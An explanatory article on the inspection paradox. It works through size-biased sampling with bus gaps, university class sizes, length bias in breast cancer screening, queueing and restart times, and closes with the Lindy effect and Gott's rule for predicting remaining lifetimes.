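# The inspection paradox: why sampled intervals look longer than average

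## How sampling by size raises the average

The inspection paradox is the difference between the average size of a set of things and the average size seen by someone who lands in one of them at random. A person who goes to a bus stop at an arbitrary time tends to arrive during one of the longer gaps between buses. A student tends to be in one of the larger classes, and a medical scan tends to find diseases that progress slowly. This happens because an item's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its size. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling, or length-biased sampling when the size is a length or duration.

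If gaps of 2 minutes and 8 minutes are equally common on a bus line, the mean gap is 5 minutes. On average, 2 of every 10 minutes of service fall in short gaps and 8 in long ones, so a moment chosen at random has an 80% chance of falling in a long gap. The mean length of the gap containing a random moment is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 minutes.

### From Bayes' rule to a general formula

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, leads to the same figure. Pick a gap blindly from the list of all gaps. The prior, meaning the probability before any evidence, is 1/2 for each length. The evidence is that a random moment fell in this gap. Over 10,000 minutes of service, that has a probability of 2 in 10,000 for any particular short gap and 8 in 10,000 for any particular long one. These are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its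 likelihood and divides by the total:

P(long, given that the moment fell in it) = (1/2 × 8) / (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 8) = 4/5

The answer, 4/5, is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. The 10,000 cancels out, so only the relative lengths matter.

Nothing here depends on there being just two sizes. Write f(x) for the proportion (or density) of items of size x, and μ for their mean. Multiplying each proportion by x, and dividing by μ so that the results still sum to one, gives the size-biased distribution:

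f\*(x) = x f(x) / μ

Its mean is the average of x² divided by μ, as Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2018), in *Size Bias for One and All*, set out in their survey of the subject. A more useful form brings in the variance, σ², which is the average squared distance of the items from their mean. The variance equals the average of x² minus μ², and substituting that gives

size-biased mean = μ + σ²/μ

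In the bus example, both kinds of gap differ from the mean by 3 minutes, so the variance is 9 and the average sampled gap is 5 + 9/5 = 6.8 minutes.

The added term is never negative, and it is zero only when all the items are the same size. The bias affects more than the mean. Arratia and colleagues show that an item from the biased sample is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as an ordinary item is. The ratio of the biased mean to the ordinary mean can take any value from 1 upwards, and it is infinite for distributions with a finite mean and an infinite variance.

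That ratio is 1 + (σ/μ)². The quantity σ/μ, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is the coefficient of variation, a measure of irregularity that does not depend on units. For the buses, the coefficient is 3/5, so the ratio is 1.36. Running twice as many buses, with gaps of 1 and 4 minutes, would shorten every gap but leave the ratio unchanged.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) applies this to AI systems that answer one question well and a similar one badly. His model is theoretical and includes no measurements of an actual system. It places all possible tasks along a line, with scattered points at which the system has the right answer. Between two points the system interpolates, and its expected error grows with the width of the gap. A user's task is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, so users meet wide gaps more often than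 they would if each gap were equally likely. If the points fall independently at random, the coefficient of variation is 1, and both the mean gap that users meet and their expected error are double what the ordinary mean gap would imply. More training shrinks the gaps in this model but does not remove the doubling. The result depends heavily on the assumption that tasks land evenly along the line, since people who asked mostly about well-covered subjects would meet fewer wide gaps.

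### Two averages of class size

The result seems paradoxical because both figures go by the name of "the average gap". A dispatcher who lists the gaps and counts each of them once gets 5 minutes. Passengers who arrive at random and report the gap they arrived in get 6.8, since four times as many of them arrive in a long gap as in a short one. Both have calculated correctly, and they have answered different questions. (Feller's bus problem, which concerns the wait and not the gap, rests on the same weighting.)

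University class sizes are the best-documented case. In *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, Feld and Grofman (1977) compared the average class size that instructors experience with the average that students experience. At the State University of New York at Stony Brook in spring 1974, the mean over 737 classes was 40.5 students, with a standard deviation of 65.8. By the formula above, the average student was in a class of 147. Among departments that offered at least 20 courses, the ratio of the two averages ranged from 1.2 in French to 12 in music, where a few very large courses drew most of the students.

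In *Relay Races and Revolving Doors*, the computer scientist Allen Downey estimated average class size from Purdue University's report on its undergraduate classes in 2013–14. He got a mean of 34.6 students when averaging over classes and 92.6 when averaging over students.

| Classes | Average per class | Average per student |
|---|---|---|
| Stony Brook, all (1974) | 40.5 | 147 |
| Stony Brook, English | 25 | 33 |
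| Stony Brook, psychology | 64 | 318 |
| Stony Brook, music | 55 | 659 |
| Purdue, all (2013–14) | 34.6 | 92.6 |

The Purdue averages are rough because the university published only the number of classes in each size range, with no upper limit for classes of 100 or more. Downey guessed a limit of 300 and spread the classes evenly within each range. On that guess, the largest classes, about 5% of the total, hold roughly 30% of the enrolments. Downey's older estimate from the same report, in *The Inspection Paradox is Everywhere*, was 31 per class and 56 per student. The per-student average depends on the squares of the class sizes, so it is very sensitive to the assumed size of the largest classes, more so than the per-class average.

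Chance variation in enrolment could not produce differences this large. If class sizes followed a Poisson distribution, as they would if many people signed up independently, the variance would equal the mean, and the formula would add exactly one student to the average. The average Purdue student would then be in a class of 35.6. The rest of the difference comes from a timetable that mixes seminars with very large lectures. Feld and Grofman pointed out that Stony Brook could have cut the average class size its students experienced by 73%, with no extra teaching, by making its classes equal in size.

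A university's choice of which average to publish affects applicants. At the University of Michigan, 57% of classes have fewer than 20 students, the sort of figure used in college rankings. Umbricht and Stange (2019), in *Perception Isn't Everything*, calculated that students there spend only 19% of their class time in classes that small, and nearly 30% with at least 100 other students. Their measure also weights classes by credits and counts discussion groups separately from lectures, so size-biased sampling explains only part of the difference. They acknowledge that the conventional figure has some use because it describes the range of classes on offer.

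Weighting by size also shifts the average of anything that varies with size. Feld and Grofman found that the average Stony Brook class had 62% of its students present, but only 52% of all registered students were attending, because large classes had worse attendance and held more of the students.

### Slow tumours in cancer screening

In medicine, the length of an interval is often related to how dangerous the disease is. A breast tumour usually passes through a period when a mammogram could detect it but the woman has no symptoms. The length of this period is the tumour's sojourn time. Berry (2008) explains in *The screening mammography paradox* that screening finds tumours in proportion to their sojourn times. Aggressive tumours have short sojourn times because they grow fast. Suppose that half of all tumours had a sojourn time of 2 months and half had one of 8 months. Of the tumours found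 in a single round of screening, 80% would be the slower-growing kind. The women with screen-detected tumours would therefore outlive other patients even if early treatment did not help them.

Berry distinguishes this length bias from lead-time bias. An example of lead-time bias is when screening finds a cancer three years before it would have caused symptoms, so survival measured from diagnosis grows by three years even if the date of death stays the same. Overdiagnosis is an extreme form of length bias, in which the tumour grows so slowly that it would never have killed the woman, even if undetected.

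Swedish records show the expected pattern. Orsini, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Subtype‐Specific Tumour Growth Rate Distributions and Interval Cancer Proportions*, studied 7,818 women in the Stockholm–Gotland region with invasive breast cancer, of whom 2,868 had attended screening regularly. Among regular attenders, screening caught 77.9% of Luminal A-like tumours, the slowest-growing type in the study, with an estimated mean doubling time of 332 days. It caught 51.1% of triple-negative tumours, the fastest-growing type, which double in about 126 days. The rest were interval cancers, which are found through symptoms between screening rounds. The study's counts imply that triple-negative tumours made up 5.4% of the cancers found by screening and 13.6% of the interval cancers.

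The detection percentages are counts, but the doubling times are less certain because they come from a model that assumes exponential growth and infers its speed partly from how each tumour was detected. Orsini and colleagues warn against reading too much into individual estimates. Direct measurements support the ordering, though. In *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, Nanaa, Manavaki and colleagues (2025) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 476 British women with interval cancers and found 281 tumours that were visible in hindsight, so they could compare each tumour's size at two dates. The median doubling time was 317 days for grade 1 tumours, the least aggressive, and 195 days for grade 3. Screening had missed all of these tumours, so the study can confirm that aggressive tumours grow faster but cannot compare them with the ones that screening caught. *Evaluation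 of optimal strategies for breast cancer screening in Ghana* reports a simulated screening programme in which the median doubling time was 309 days for screen-detected cancers and 168 days for interval cancers.

The chance of detection is exactly proportional to sojourn time only for a single round of screening. If the tumours with sojourn times of 2 and 8 months are screened with a perfect test every 4 months, the test detects all the slow tumours and half the fast ones, so slow tumours make up two thirds of those detected instead of 80%. Testing every 2 months would detect every tumour and eliminate the bias. *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology* cites the theory that length bias is greatest at the first round and nearly gone by the third if rounds are close together, but reports that it apparently persisted among cancers from later rounds. Most of those cancers came from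 the second round, and the interval between rounds may have been too long to catch the fastest tumours.

Researchers disagree about how much of the survival advantage of screen-detected cancers comes from length bias. Berry judged length bias more important than lead-time bias in breast cancer, and argued that adjusting for stage and other known tumour features does not remove it. *Explaining the difference in prognosis between screen-detected and symptomatic breast cancers*, a study of 19,411 women in the West Midlands of the United Kingdom, found a survival difference of less than one percentage point after adjusting for lead time, tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes. The two positions are closer than they appear, because adjusting for a feature associated with growth rate also removes some of the length bias. Measurements by Nanaa and colleagues indicate that grade is such a feature.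 The West Midlands figures do count against a large hidden survival advantage among tumours with similar measured features.

### Recovering the ordinary average

If an item's chance of being sampled is proportional to its size, weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its size removes the bias. Suppose 100 random moments on the bus line yield 20 gaps of 2 minutes and 80 gaps of 8 minutes. The short gaps get a weight of 1/2 each and the long gaps 1/8 each, so each group has a total weight of 10. The two lengths again count equally, and the weighted mean is 5 minutes. Dividing the number of observations by the sum of the inverse gap lengths gives the same result in one step: 100 / (20/2 + 80/8) = 5.

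Downey tested the method on the Purdue data by drawing 500 class sizes as students would report them and reweighting the sample. The result came close to the true distribution but had slightly too few small classes. The method is least reliable for small classes because they rarely enter the sample and carry large weights when they do. Purdue had 138 classes with a single student, about 2% of all its classes, and a sample of 500 students would most likely include none of those students.

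The correction is most useful where only the biased sample exists. A count of the people in prison on a given day over-represents long sentences, because those who serve them are there on more days. Using federal prison data from 2019, Downey found a mean sentence of almost 13 years among current inmates and, after reweighting, a mean of about 3.6 years among all sentences. Here too, the corrected mean depends mostly on the shortest sentences. The data do not include exact lengths for sentences under a year, so he assumed a minimum of about a week. A minimum of a month would have raised the corrected mean to about 4.2 years.

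Items of size zero never enter the sample, so no weighting can account for them. If a university has equal numbers of classes with 0, 2 and 8 students, the mean class size is 3.3. Students' reports would be the same without the empty classes, so weighting each report by the inverse of class size gives 5, the mean for classes with students. Downey considers a disease in which 70% of infected people infect nobody and the other 30% infect between 1 and 15 people each, for an overall mean of 2.4. Tracing patients back to whoever infected them would reach only the 30%. Inverse weighting of that sample would give a mean of 8, which is correct for people who pass the disease on but more than three times the mean for all infected people.

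The method also requires each item's inclusion probability, its chance of entering the sample, which need not be proportional to its size. Downey notes that someone who stays in a prison for a time y overlaps with a prisoner whose term is x with a probability proportional to x + y. On the bus line, an observer who stands at the stop for 10 minutes and records every gap that overlaps that time will record short and long gaps in the ratio 12 to 18, with a mean of 5.6 minutes. Weighting those records by 1/x would overcorrect and give 3.6 minutes. Weighting them by 1/(x + 10) gives the true mean of 5 minutes.

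In cancer screening, nobody knows the right weights, because sojourn times can't be observed and the chance that a mammogram reveals a tumour changes as the tumour grows. Orsini and colleagues estimate that chance at 32% for a tumour 10 millimetres in diameter and 98% for one of 20 millimetres. Researchers can still examine how large the bias might plausibly be. *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* describes a plan to assume two hidden populations of tumours, one easier to detect by screening and less often fatal, and see how much the estimated benefit of screening changes.

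## Why the average wait for a bus exceeds half the average gap

Passengers who arrive at random tend to arrive during the longer gaps between buses, so their average wait is more than half the average gap. On the line with equally common gaps of 2 and 8 minutes, the mean wait is 3.4 minutes, although half the mean gap is only 2.5 minutes. The mathematician William Feller, who wrote a standard probability textbook, presented a version of the problem in which two plausible arguments give different answers.

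### Feller's two arguments

Arratia and Goldstein (2018) paraphrase the problem in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*. Buses arrive as a Poisson process with a mean gap of 1, so the gaps are independent and exponentially distributed, and the chance that a gap lasts longer than s is e^(−s). The problem is to find the mean wait for a passenger who arrives at an arbitrary time.

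Suppose the gaps between buses are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. One argument uses the fact that this distribution is memoryless. A gap that has already lasted 3 units of time is, on average, no closer to ending than one that has just begun, so the mean wait is 1 whenever the passenger arrives. The other argument uses symmetry. The passenger is equally likely to arrive at any point between two buses, so the mean wait should be half the mean gap, or 1/2.

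When the gaps between buses are exponential with a mean of 1, the average wait is also 1. The passenger arrives, on average, halfway through a gap, as the symmetry argument states, but the mean length of that gap is 2, not the 1 used in the argument. Exponential gaps with a mean of 1 have a variance of 1, so the size-biased mean is 1 + 1/1 = 2, and the average wait is half of that.

Arratia and colleagues call the reasoning behind both answers faulty because it relies on the ordinary distribution of gaps. This seems too harsh on the memorylessness argument. With exponential gaps, the mean remaining wait is 1 no matter how long ago the last bus left, so the overall mean wait is also 1. But the argument works only for exponential gaps, and it leaves out the size bias.

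The problem is older than Feller's book. In *On congested trams*, an essay of September 1922, the Tokyo physicist Torahiko Terada explained that a passenger's chance of meeting an interval of a given length depends on the frequency of such intervals multiplied by their length. Masuda and Hiraoka translated the essay in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (2020) and consider it one of the earliest scientific accounts of the paradox. Arratia and colleagues suggest that the general theory perhaps began with the mathematician Joseph Doob.

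### The formula for the mean wait

A renewal process is a sequence of events whose gaps are independent and come from the same distribution. A Poisson process is the special case with exponentially distributed gaps. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni, 2021) derives the mean wait for any renewal process from the gaps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that an observer would record at a bus stop over a long time.

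1. A random moment falls in gap Tᵢ with probability Tᵢ / (T₁ + … + Tₙ).
2. Within that gap, the moment is equally likely to be anywhere, so the mean time left is Tᵢ/2.
3. Multiplying these and adding up over all the gaps gives (T₁² + … + Tₙ²) / 2(T₁ + … + Tₙ).

Each length enters twice, once because long gaps catch more passengers and once because they keep those passengers waiting longer. As the number of gaps grows, the expression approaches the average of x² divided by 2μ. This is half the size-biased mean, μ + σ²/μ, so

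mean wait = μ/2 + σ²/(2μ)

On the line with gaps of 2 and 8 minutes, the mean wait is 2.5 + 9/10 = 3.4 minutes. A direct calculation gives the same result. 20% of passengers arrive during a short gap and wait 1 minute on average, while 80% arrive during a long one and wait 4. As *The Inspector's Paradox* (2026) points out, more variable gaps always lengthen the mean wait, even if the mean gap stays the same. The four schedules below all have a mean gap of 5 minutes.

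| Schedule | Variance of gaps | Mean gap around a random moment | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus every 5 minutes | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Gaps of 2 and 8 minutes, equally common | 9 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Poisson process | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Three buses together every 15 minutes | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last schedule is not a renewal process, since two gaps of zero always follow a gap of 15 minutes. The formula still holds because its derivation needs only stable long-run averages, not independent gaps. It therefore also applies to real buses, which often bunch. Masuda and Porter (2020) mention in *The Waiting-Time Paradox* that Masuda several times saw three British buses for the same destination arrive one behind another.

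### Time since the last bus and time until the next

The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of waits as well as the average. Let a be the age of the gap when the passenger arrives, meaning the time since the last bus, and let r be its residual life, the time until the next one. The passenger's gap has length x with density x f(x)/μ, the size-biased distribution. Given that length, the age is equally likely to be anything from 0 to x, so its density is 1/x. When the two densities are multiplied, x cancels and leaves f(x)/μ. Since x = a + r, the joint density of age and residual life is

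f(a + r) / μ

Swapping the age a and the residual life r leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Age and residual life therefore have the same distribution, and the mean of each is half the size-biased mean. In the example, passengers arrive on average 3.4 minutes after one bus and 3.4 minutes before the next, so the gap they arrive in averages 6.8 minutes.

Summing the joint density over all ages gives the distribution of the wait alone. Masuda and Hiraoka show that its density at r is the proportion of gaps longer than r, divided by μ. In the example, all gaps last at least 2 minutes and half last 8, so the density is 1/5 per minute for the first 2 minutes and 1/10 for the next 6. So 40% of passengers wait less than 2 minutes, and the other 60% wait between 2 and 8.

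For Poisson buses with a mean gap of 1, the joint density of the age a and residual life r is e^(−(a + r)) = e^(−a) × e^(−r), so the two are independent and each has the same distribution as an ordinary gap. Arratia and Goldstein describe this as a coincidence that hides the size bias. The gap that contains the wait is still twice as long on average as an ordinary gap. The wait and an ordinary gap have the same distribution only when the gaps are exponential.

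### Waits longer than the mean gap

In terms of the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, the formula becomes

mean wait = (μ/2) × (1 + (σ/μ)²)

If the coefficient is 1, as for Poisson buses, the mean wait equals the mean gap. If it is above 1, the mean wait is longer than the mean gap, so passengers who arrive at random wait longer on average than those who just miss a bus and have to wait a whole gap. When the buses travel in threes, for example, two out of three have another right behind them, so a passenger who has just missed a bus waits 0, 0 or 15 minutes, an average of 5. A passenger who arrives at random always arrives during a 15-minute gap and waits 7.5 minutes on average.

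Pal and colleagues give an example with a smooth distribution, a Weibull distribution whose coefficient of variation is √5. By their formula, the mean wait is three times the mean gap. (They print 1.6 times, apparently because they forgot to square the coefficient.)

For a given mean gap, the mean wait has no upper limit. If the variance of the gaps is infinite, so is the mean wait, even when the mean gap is finite. Masuda and Hiraoka consider one such distribution, with density 2/(1 + x)³ and a mean gap of 1. Each passenger's wait is still finite, and half of the passengers wait less than 1. But very long gaps, though rare, take up so much of the total time that the average keeps growing as more passengers report their waits. Masuda and Hiraoka are concerned with human activity and earthquakes, where the times between events often have very long tails, and they do not claim that buses behave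 this way.

### Conditions for the formula

The formula applies only if the mean gap is finite and passengers arrive independently of the buses. People who check the timetable can wait less than the formula predicts. Someone who starts timing when a bus leaves waits an ordinary gap, which is 5 minutes in the example.

The buses must also have been running for a long time. Suppose that a Poisson process with a mean gap of 1 starts with a bus at time 0, and a passenger arrives at time t. The time since the last bus can't exceed t, so its mean is 1 − e^(−t) rather than 1. The mean wait for the next bus is 1 at every t because exponential gaps are memoryless. The gap around the passenger therefore has a mean length of 2 − e^(−t), which is 1 at t = 0, 1.63 at t = 1 and 1.95 at t = 3.

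With other distributions, the mean wait can also depend on the arrival time, sometimes no matter how long the line has been running. If the line with gaps of 2 and 8 minutes starts with a bus at noon, all its buses come at even minutes. Hours later, passengers who arrive just after an even minute still wait 4.4 minutes on average, and those who arrive just before one wait 2.4. The 3.4-minute average is for passengers whose arrivals are spread evenly over time.

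### Trams in Tokyo and buses in Seattle

Terada tested his argument on the evening of June 19, 1922, by recording for 45 minutes when trams passed a point near Jimbocho station. Most of the intervals were under 2 minutes, but he estimated that a random passenger had about a 3 in 4 chance of arriving during a longer one. Masuda and Hiraoka found errors in his counts and recalculated the intervals from his table of times. For both directions together, the mean interval was 138 seconds and the coefficient of variation was 0.93. The mean wait was therefore 129 seconds, close to what a Poisson process would give.

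For southbound trams alone, they got a mean wait of 149 seconds, longer than the mean interval of 130. The wait is longer only because of one interval of almost 12 minutes, between the start of Terada's observations and the first southbound tram. Without it, his times give a mean interval of 100 seconds and a mean wait of 75. Leaving it out understates the irregularity, since the true gap was at least that long, but 20 southbound trams are too few to determine whether the mean wait exceeds the mean interval.

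Terada also explained why the trams became irregular. When a tram is late, more people are waiting for it, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind. Fewer people are then waiting for the tram after it, which catches up. Masuda and Hiraoka found a correlation of 0.52 between the length of an interval and how crowded the next tram was, so passengers who took the first tram to arrive were likely to have a long wait and a crowded ride.

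Buses in Seattle were much more regular. In *The Waiting Time Paradox, or, Why Is My Bus Always Late?*, Jake VanderPlas used scheduled and actual arrival times from the second quarter of 2016 for the C, D and E lines at a downtown stop. He selected buses with scheduled gaps of 10, 12 or 15 minutes and grouped them by line, direction and gap. He then treated the buses in each group as if they had run in a single sequence and simulated a million passengers arriving at random.

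The average waits were "perhaps a minute or two longer than half the scheduled interval". For a 10-minute service, that means a wait of about 6 or 7 minutes, compared with 5 if buses were perfectly regular and 10 if they arrived as a Poisson process. By the formula, the gaps would then have a standard deviation of roughly 4.5 to 6.3 minutes. VanderPlas concluded that the inspection paradox is real for these buses, but that their mean wait does not equal the mean gap.

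Buses set out according to a timetable, so their arrivals don't follow a Poisson process, in which the chance of a bus in the next minute is the same however long ago the last one came. In Seattle, the gaps between buses clustered around their scheduled length in a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which was wider near the end of a route than near the start.

*Modeling Wait Times*, a chapter of a data science textbook, uses the same data to simulate 100,000 passengers waiting for northbound C buses scheduled 12 minutes apart. The stop is near the end of that route, where the gaps vary more. The median wait was 6.45 minutes, and a quarter of passengers waited more than 10.55 minutes. These figures would be 6 and 9 minutes if the buses were perfectly regular, and 8.3 and 16.6 minutes if they arrived as a Poisson process. The simulation draws each bus's delay independently, so it ignores any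 tendency for the same traffic to delay neighbouring buses.

### Queues and restarted tasks

The formula also applies to people waiting for a server to finish with someone else. Cooper, Niu and Srinivasan (1998), in *Some reflections on the Renewal-theory paradox in queueing theory*, give as a prime example the Pollaczek–Khintchine formula, which covers a single server whose customers arrive as a Poisson process. A customer who finds the server busy has probably arrived during one of the longer jobs, and the mean time left on that job is μ/2 + σ²/(2μ), where μ and σ² are now the mean and variance of job lengths. If the server is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the mean time in the queue is this amount multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ). If the server is busy half the time and jobs of 2 and 8 minutes are equally common, the mean wait is 3.4 minutes. If every job took 5 minutes, it would be 2.5 minutes.

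Pal and colleagues use the paradox to explain why restarting a task can make it finish sooner. Physicists call this stochastic resetting and study it in systems such as particles searching for a target and randomized computer algorithms. If restarts are random and very rare, a restart is equally likely to come at any moment during the task, like a passenger's arrival at a bus stop. Without the restart, the task would need another μ/2 + σ²/(2μ) on average. With it, the task begins again and needs μ on average. Rare restarts therefore reduce the mean completion time if the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, is above 1, and increase it if the coefficient is below 1.

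If a program takes 1 minute on 90% of its runs and 41 minutes on the rest, its mean running time is 5 minutes and its coefficient of variation is 2.4. At a random moment in a long series of runs, the current run has 16.9 minutes left on average, so restarting saves an average of 11.9 minutes. Restarting helps only if the new run gets a new random duration. If a particular input always takes 41 minutes, restarting wastes the time already spent on it.

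A task that takes 2 or 8 minutes with equal probability has a coefficient of variation of 0.6. At a random moment it has 3.4 minutes left on average, while a fresh start would take 5, so rare restarts slow it down. Pal and colleagues caution that more frequent restarts, or restarts at fixed intervals, may still help such a task. Restarting this one whenever it hasn't finished after 2 minutes gives each attempt a 50% chance of success and reduces the mean completion time from 5 minutes to 4.

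Restarting often takes time. If each restart adds an average delay d, rare restarts help only when (σ/μ)² exceeds 1 + 2d/μ. Pal and colleagues apply this to enzymes, which sometimes release a molecule before the reaction is complete and then need time to bind another. Early release can speed up production if reaction times vary enough to make up for the delay.

A restart can also launch several independent copies of the task and stop when the first one finishes, which can help even when a simple restart would not. For the task of 2 or 8 minutes, the faster of two copies takes 3.5 minutes on average, slightly longer than the 3.4 minutes the original has left. The fastest of three takes 2.75 minutes on average, so a rare restart with three copies saves time.

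## Predicting how long something will last from its age: the Lindy effect and Gott's rule

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some kinds of things to have a longer expected remaining life the older they get. For example, the program that usually takes 1 minute but sometimes takes 41 has an average of 5 minutes left when it starts, but 40 if it is still running after the first minute. Gott's rule, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993, uses a thing's age to predict that it will last at least as long again with probability 1/2. The rule holds on average over things found in progress, but it can be badly wrong about a thing whose age is known.

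### Three claims under one name

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the Lindy effect in 1982 after an anecdote about Lindy's, a delicatessen whose regulars speculated about how long comedians' careers would last. Nassim Taleb developed the idea in *Antifragile* (2012), writing that we can expect a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that the term has no agreed definition and that some of the claims made under it are incompatible.

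The broad claim is only that expected remaining life rises with age. This holds whenever the hazard rate, the rate at which things still going at a given age come to an end, falls with age. If the hazard rate is constant, lifetimes are exponential and remaining life doesn't depend on age, as with the gaps between buses that arrive as a Poisson process.

The narrow claims are that remaining life equals age, either on average or at the median. For either to hold at every age, lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond t is proportional to 1/t^α. The mean remaining life equals age when α is 2, and the median equals age when α is 1, so no distribution satisfies both claims at every age.

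| Lifetimes | Mean time left at age 10 | Median time left at age 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 5 years | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | infinite | 10 years |

At age 20, the finite Pareto figures double and the exponential ones stay the same.

### How a mixture of hazard rates produces the effect

Ord shows that the effect can occur without anything growing stronger, although Taleb associates it with things that grow stronger under stress. Suppose that half of all devices have a constant hazard rate of 1/2 per year, and so a mean life of 2 years, while the other half have a rate of 1/8 and a mean life of 8 years. The mean remaining life of a new device is 5 years. After 4 years, 14% of the fragile devices and 61% of the durable ones still work, so durable devices make up 82% of the survivors and the mean remaining life is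 6.9 years. After 8 years, it is 7.7 years. The mean rises because the fragile devices tend to fail sooner, even though each surviving device is as likely to fail in the next year as when it was new.

Mean remaining life in this mixture can never exceed 8 years. For the effect to continue indefinitely, the mixture must include hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. Ord considers a rate k that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. Averaging the survival probability e^(−kt) over these rates gives

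chance of lasting beyond t = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When t is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with exponent 1, so the median remaining life approaches the current age.

The mixture may exist only in an observer's beliefs. An atom of an isotope with an unknown half-life does not change as it ages, but every hour without a decay is evidence that the half-life is long. The Lindy effect can appear even among things that wear out, as long as their hazard rates grow no faster than a power of age. It disappears if hazard rates grow exponentially, which may explain why human lifetimes do not show it.

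*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) tested the Lindy effect on Wikipedia by sorting its content into six clusters and fitting a Weibull distribution to each. The hazard rate of a Weibull distribution is constant if its shape parameter is 1 and falls with age if the parameter is smaller. All six values were between 0.17 and 0.35, which supports the broad claim that things become less likely to end as they age. Highly volatile content had the lowest value, perhaps because editors have repeatedly validated the volatile facts that survive. A falling hazard rate cannot show whether individual facts became more secure or the weaker ones disappeared, and it does not imply that remaining life equals age.

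The Lindy effect and the inspection paradox can occur separately. The inspection paradox arises because an observer is more likely to encounter long lifetimes, whereas the Lindy effect means that expected remaining life increases with age. When buses arrive as a Poisson process, the paradox occurs without the Lindy effect, because the time since the last bus doesn't help predict the wait. A publisher who followed every book from its publication date could observe a Lindy effect without size bias, since each book would count once.

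### Gott's rule and the Berlin Wall

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, an assumption called the temporal Copernican principle, according to his account quoted in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000). On that assumption, the visit had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over, so its remaining life would be three times its age. At the end, its remaining life would be a third of its age. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

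The general rule follows in the same way. If the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's life, the fraction of the life already over is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The thing will last at least Y times its present age again if that fraction is no more than 1/(1 + Y), so

P(it lasts at least Y times its present age again) = 1/(1 + Y)

Gott usually gives a 95% interval for the remaining lifetime, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For the Wall, the interval was about two and a half months to 312 years.

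Gott's rule holds for things found in progress at a random moment, whatever their lifetimes. The joint density of age and residual life depends only on their sum, so a thing with a given lifetime is equally likely to be found at any point in it. Half of the things in progress are therefore in the first half of their lives. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, calls this conclusion trivial because it concerns things whose age is unknown.

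Knowing the age can change the answer completely. Suppose that lifetimes of 2 and 8 years are equally common.

| Age when found | Share of things in progress | True chance of lasting as long again | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 to 2 years | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 4 years | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 to 8 years | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| All ages | 100% | 50% | 50% |

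Something aged 3 must have an 8-year life, so it has 5 years left and is certain to last at least another 3. Something aged 5 has only 3 years left, so it cannot last another 5. Gott's rule gives each a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has, which is correct only as an average over all ages.

Ord makes the same point about estimates. Someone who always guesses that the time left equals the present age will be too high half the time and too low the other half, for any distribution of lifetimes, including that of humans. The guesses can still be far off, and in the example they miss by 3.4 years on average. Someone who knew that all lifetimes were 2 or 8 years could reduce the average error to 1.2 years, because anything older than 2 must last until 8.

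### The objection that duration and age cancel out

Gott later restated his argument in Bayesian terms. The method starts with a prior for the total duration T, then multiplies it by 1/T for all durations at least as long as the observed age. The factor is 1/T because something that lasts longer is less likely to be at any particular age when observed.

Caves, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (in *The Doomsday Argument*) and the physicist Ken Olum (in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, 2000) object that this calculation omits the inspection paradox. A longer-lived thing is more likely to be in progress at a random moment, so finding it in progress multiplies the prior for a total lifetime T by T. Learning its age then multiplies the result by 1/T, and the two factors cancel.

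Suppose someone comes across a thing at a random moment and learns that it is 1 year old. Lifetimes of 2 and 8 years have equal priors. Multiplying each prior by the factor for being in progress and then by the factor for age gives

odds of a short life to a long one = (1/2 × 2 × 1/2) : (1/2 × 8 × 1/8) = 1 : 1

Without the factor for being in progress, the odds would be (1/2 × 1/2) : (1/2 × 1/8), or 4 to 1, so the short life would have a probability of 80%. With both factors, the age only rules out lifetimes shorter than itself, which is what someone who had watched the thing from its beginning would also conclude.

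Olum checks this against radioactive decay, where the prior is known from physics. Including both factors gives the correct distribution of lifetimes, while omitting T does not. Caves describes an excited atom with a mean life of 20 minutes that has already lasted 15. Gott's rule gives it a 1 in 5 chance of lasting at least another hour, but the true chance is e^(−3), or 5%.

According to Bostrom, the factor T would not apply if the period from which the observation comes always matched the life of the thing observed. This would be true of an archive with exactly one photograph of each thing, taken at a random moment in its life. Short-lived and long-lived things would then appear equally often, and a photograph of a thing aged 1 would give the 2-year life a probability of 80%. But if an observer might also have looked before the thing began or after it ended, as with a traveller who happens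 upon a wall, finding it in progress favours a long life.

### The prior that Gott's rule requires

Gott's rule can still be right for a thing of known age if the prior has a particular form. Under the rule, a thing of age t has probability t/T of lasting at least T in total, so its total duration has density t/T². If finding the thing in progress and learning its age only rule out durations below t, the prior must be proportional to 1/T². Beyond any given age, this is the Pareto distribution with exponent 1, for which median remaining life equals age.

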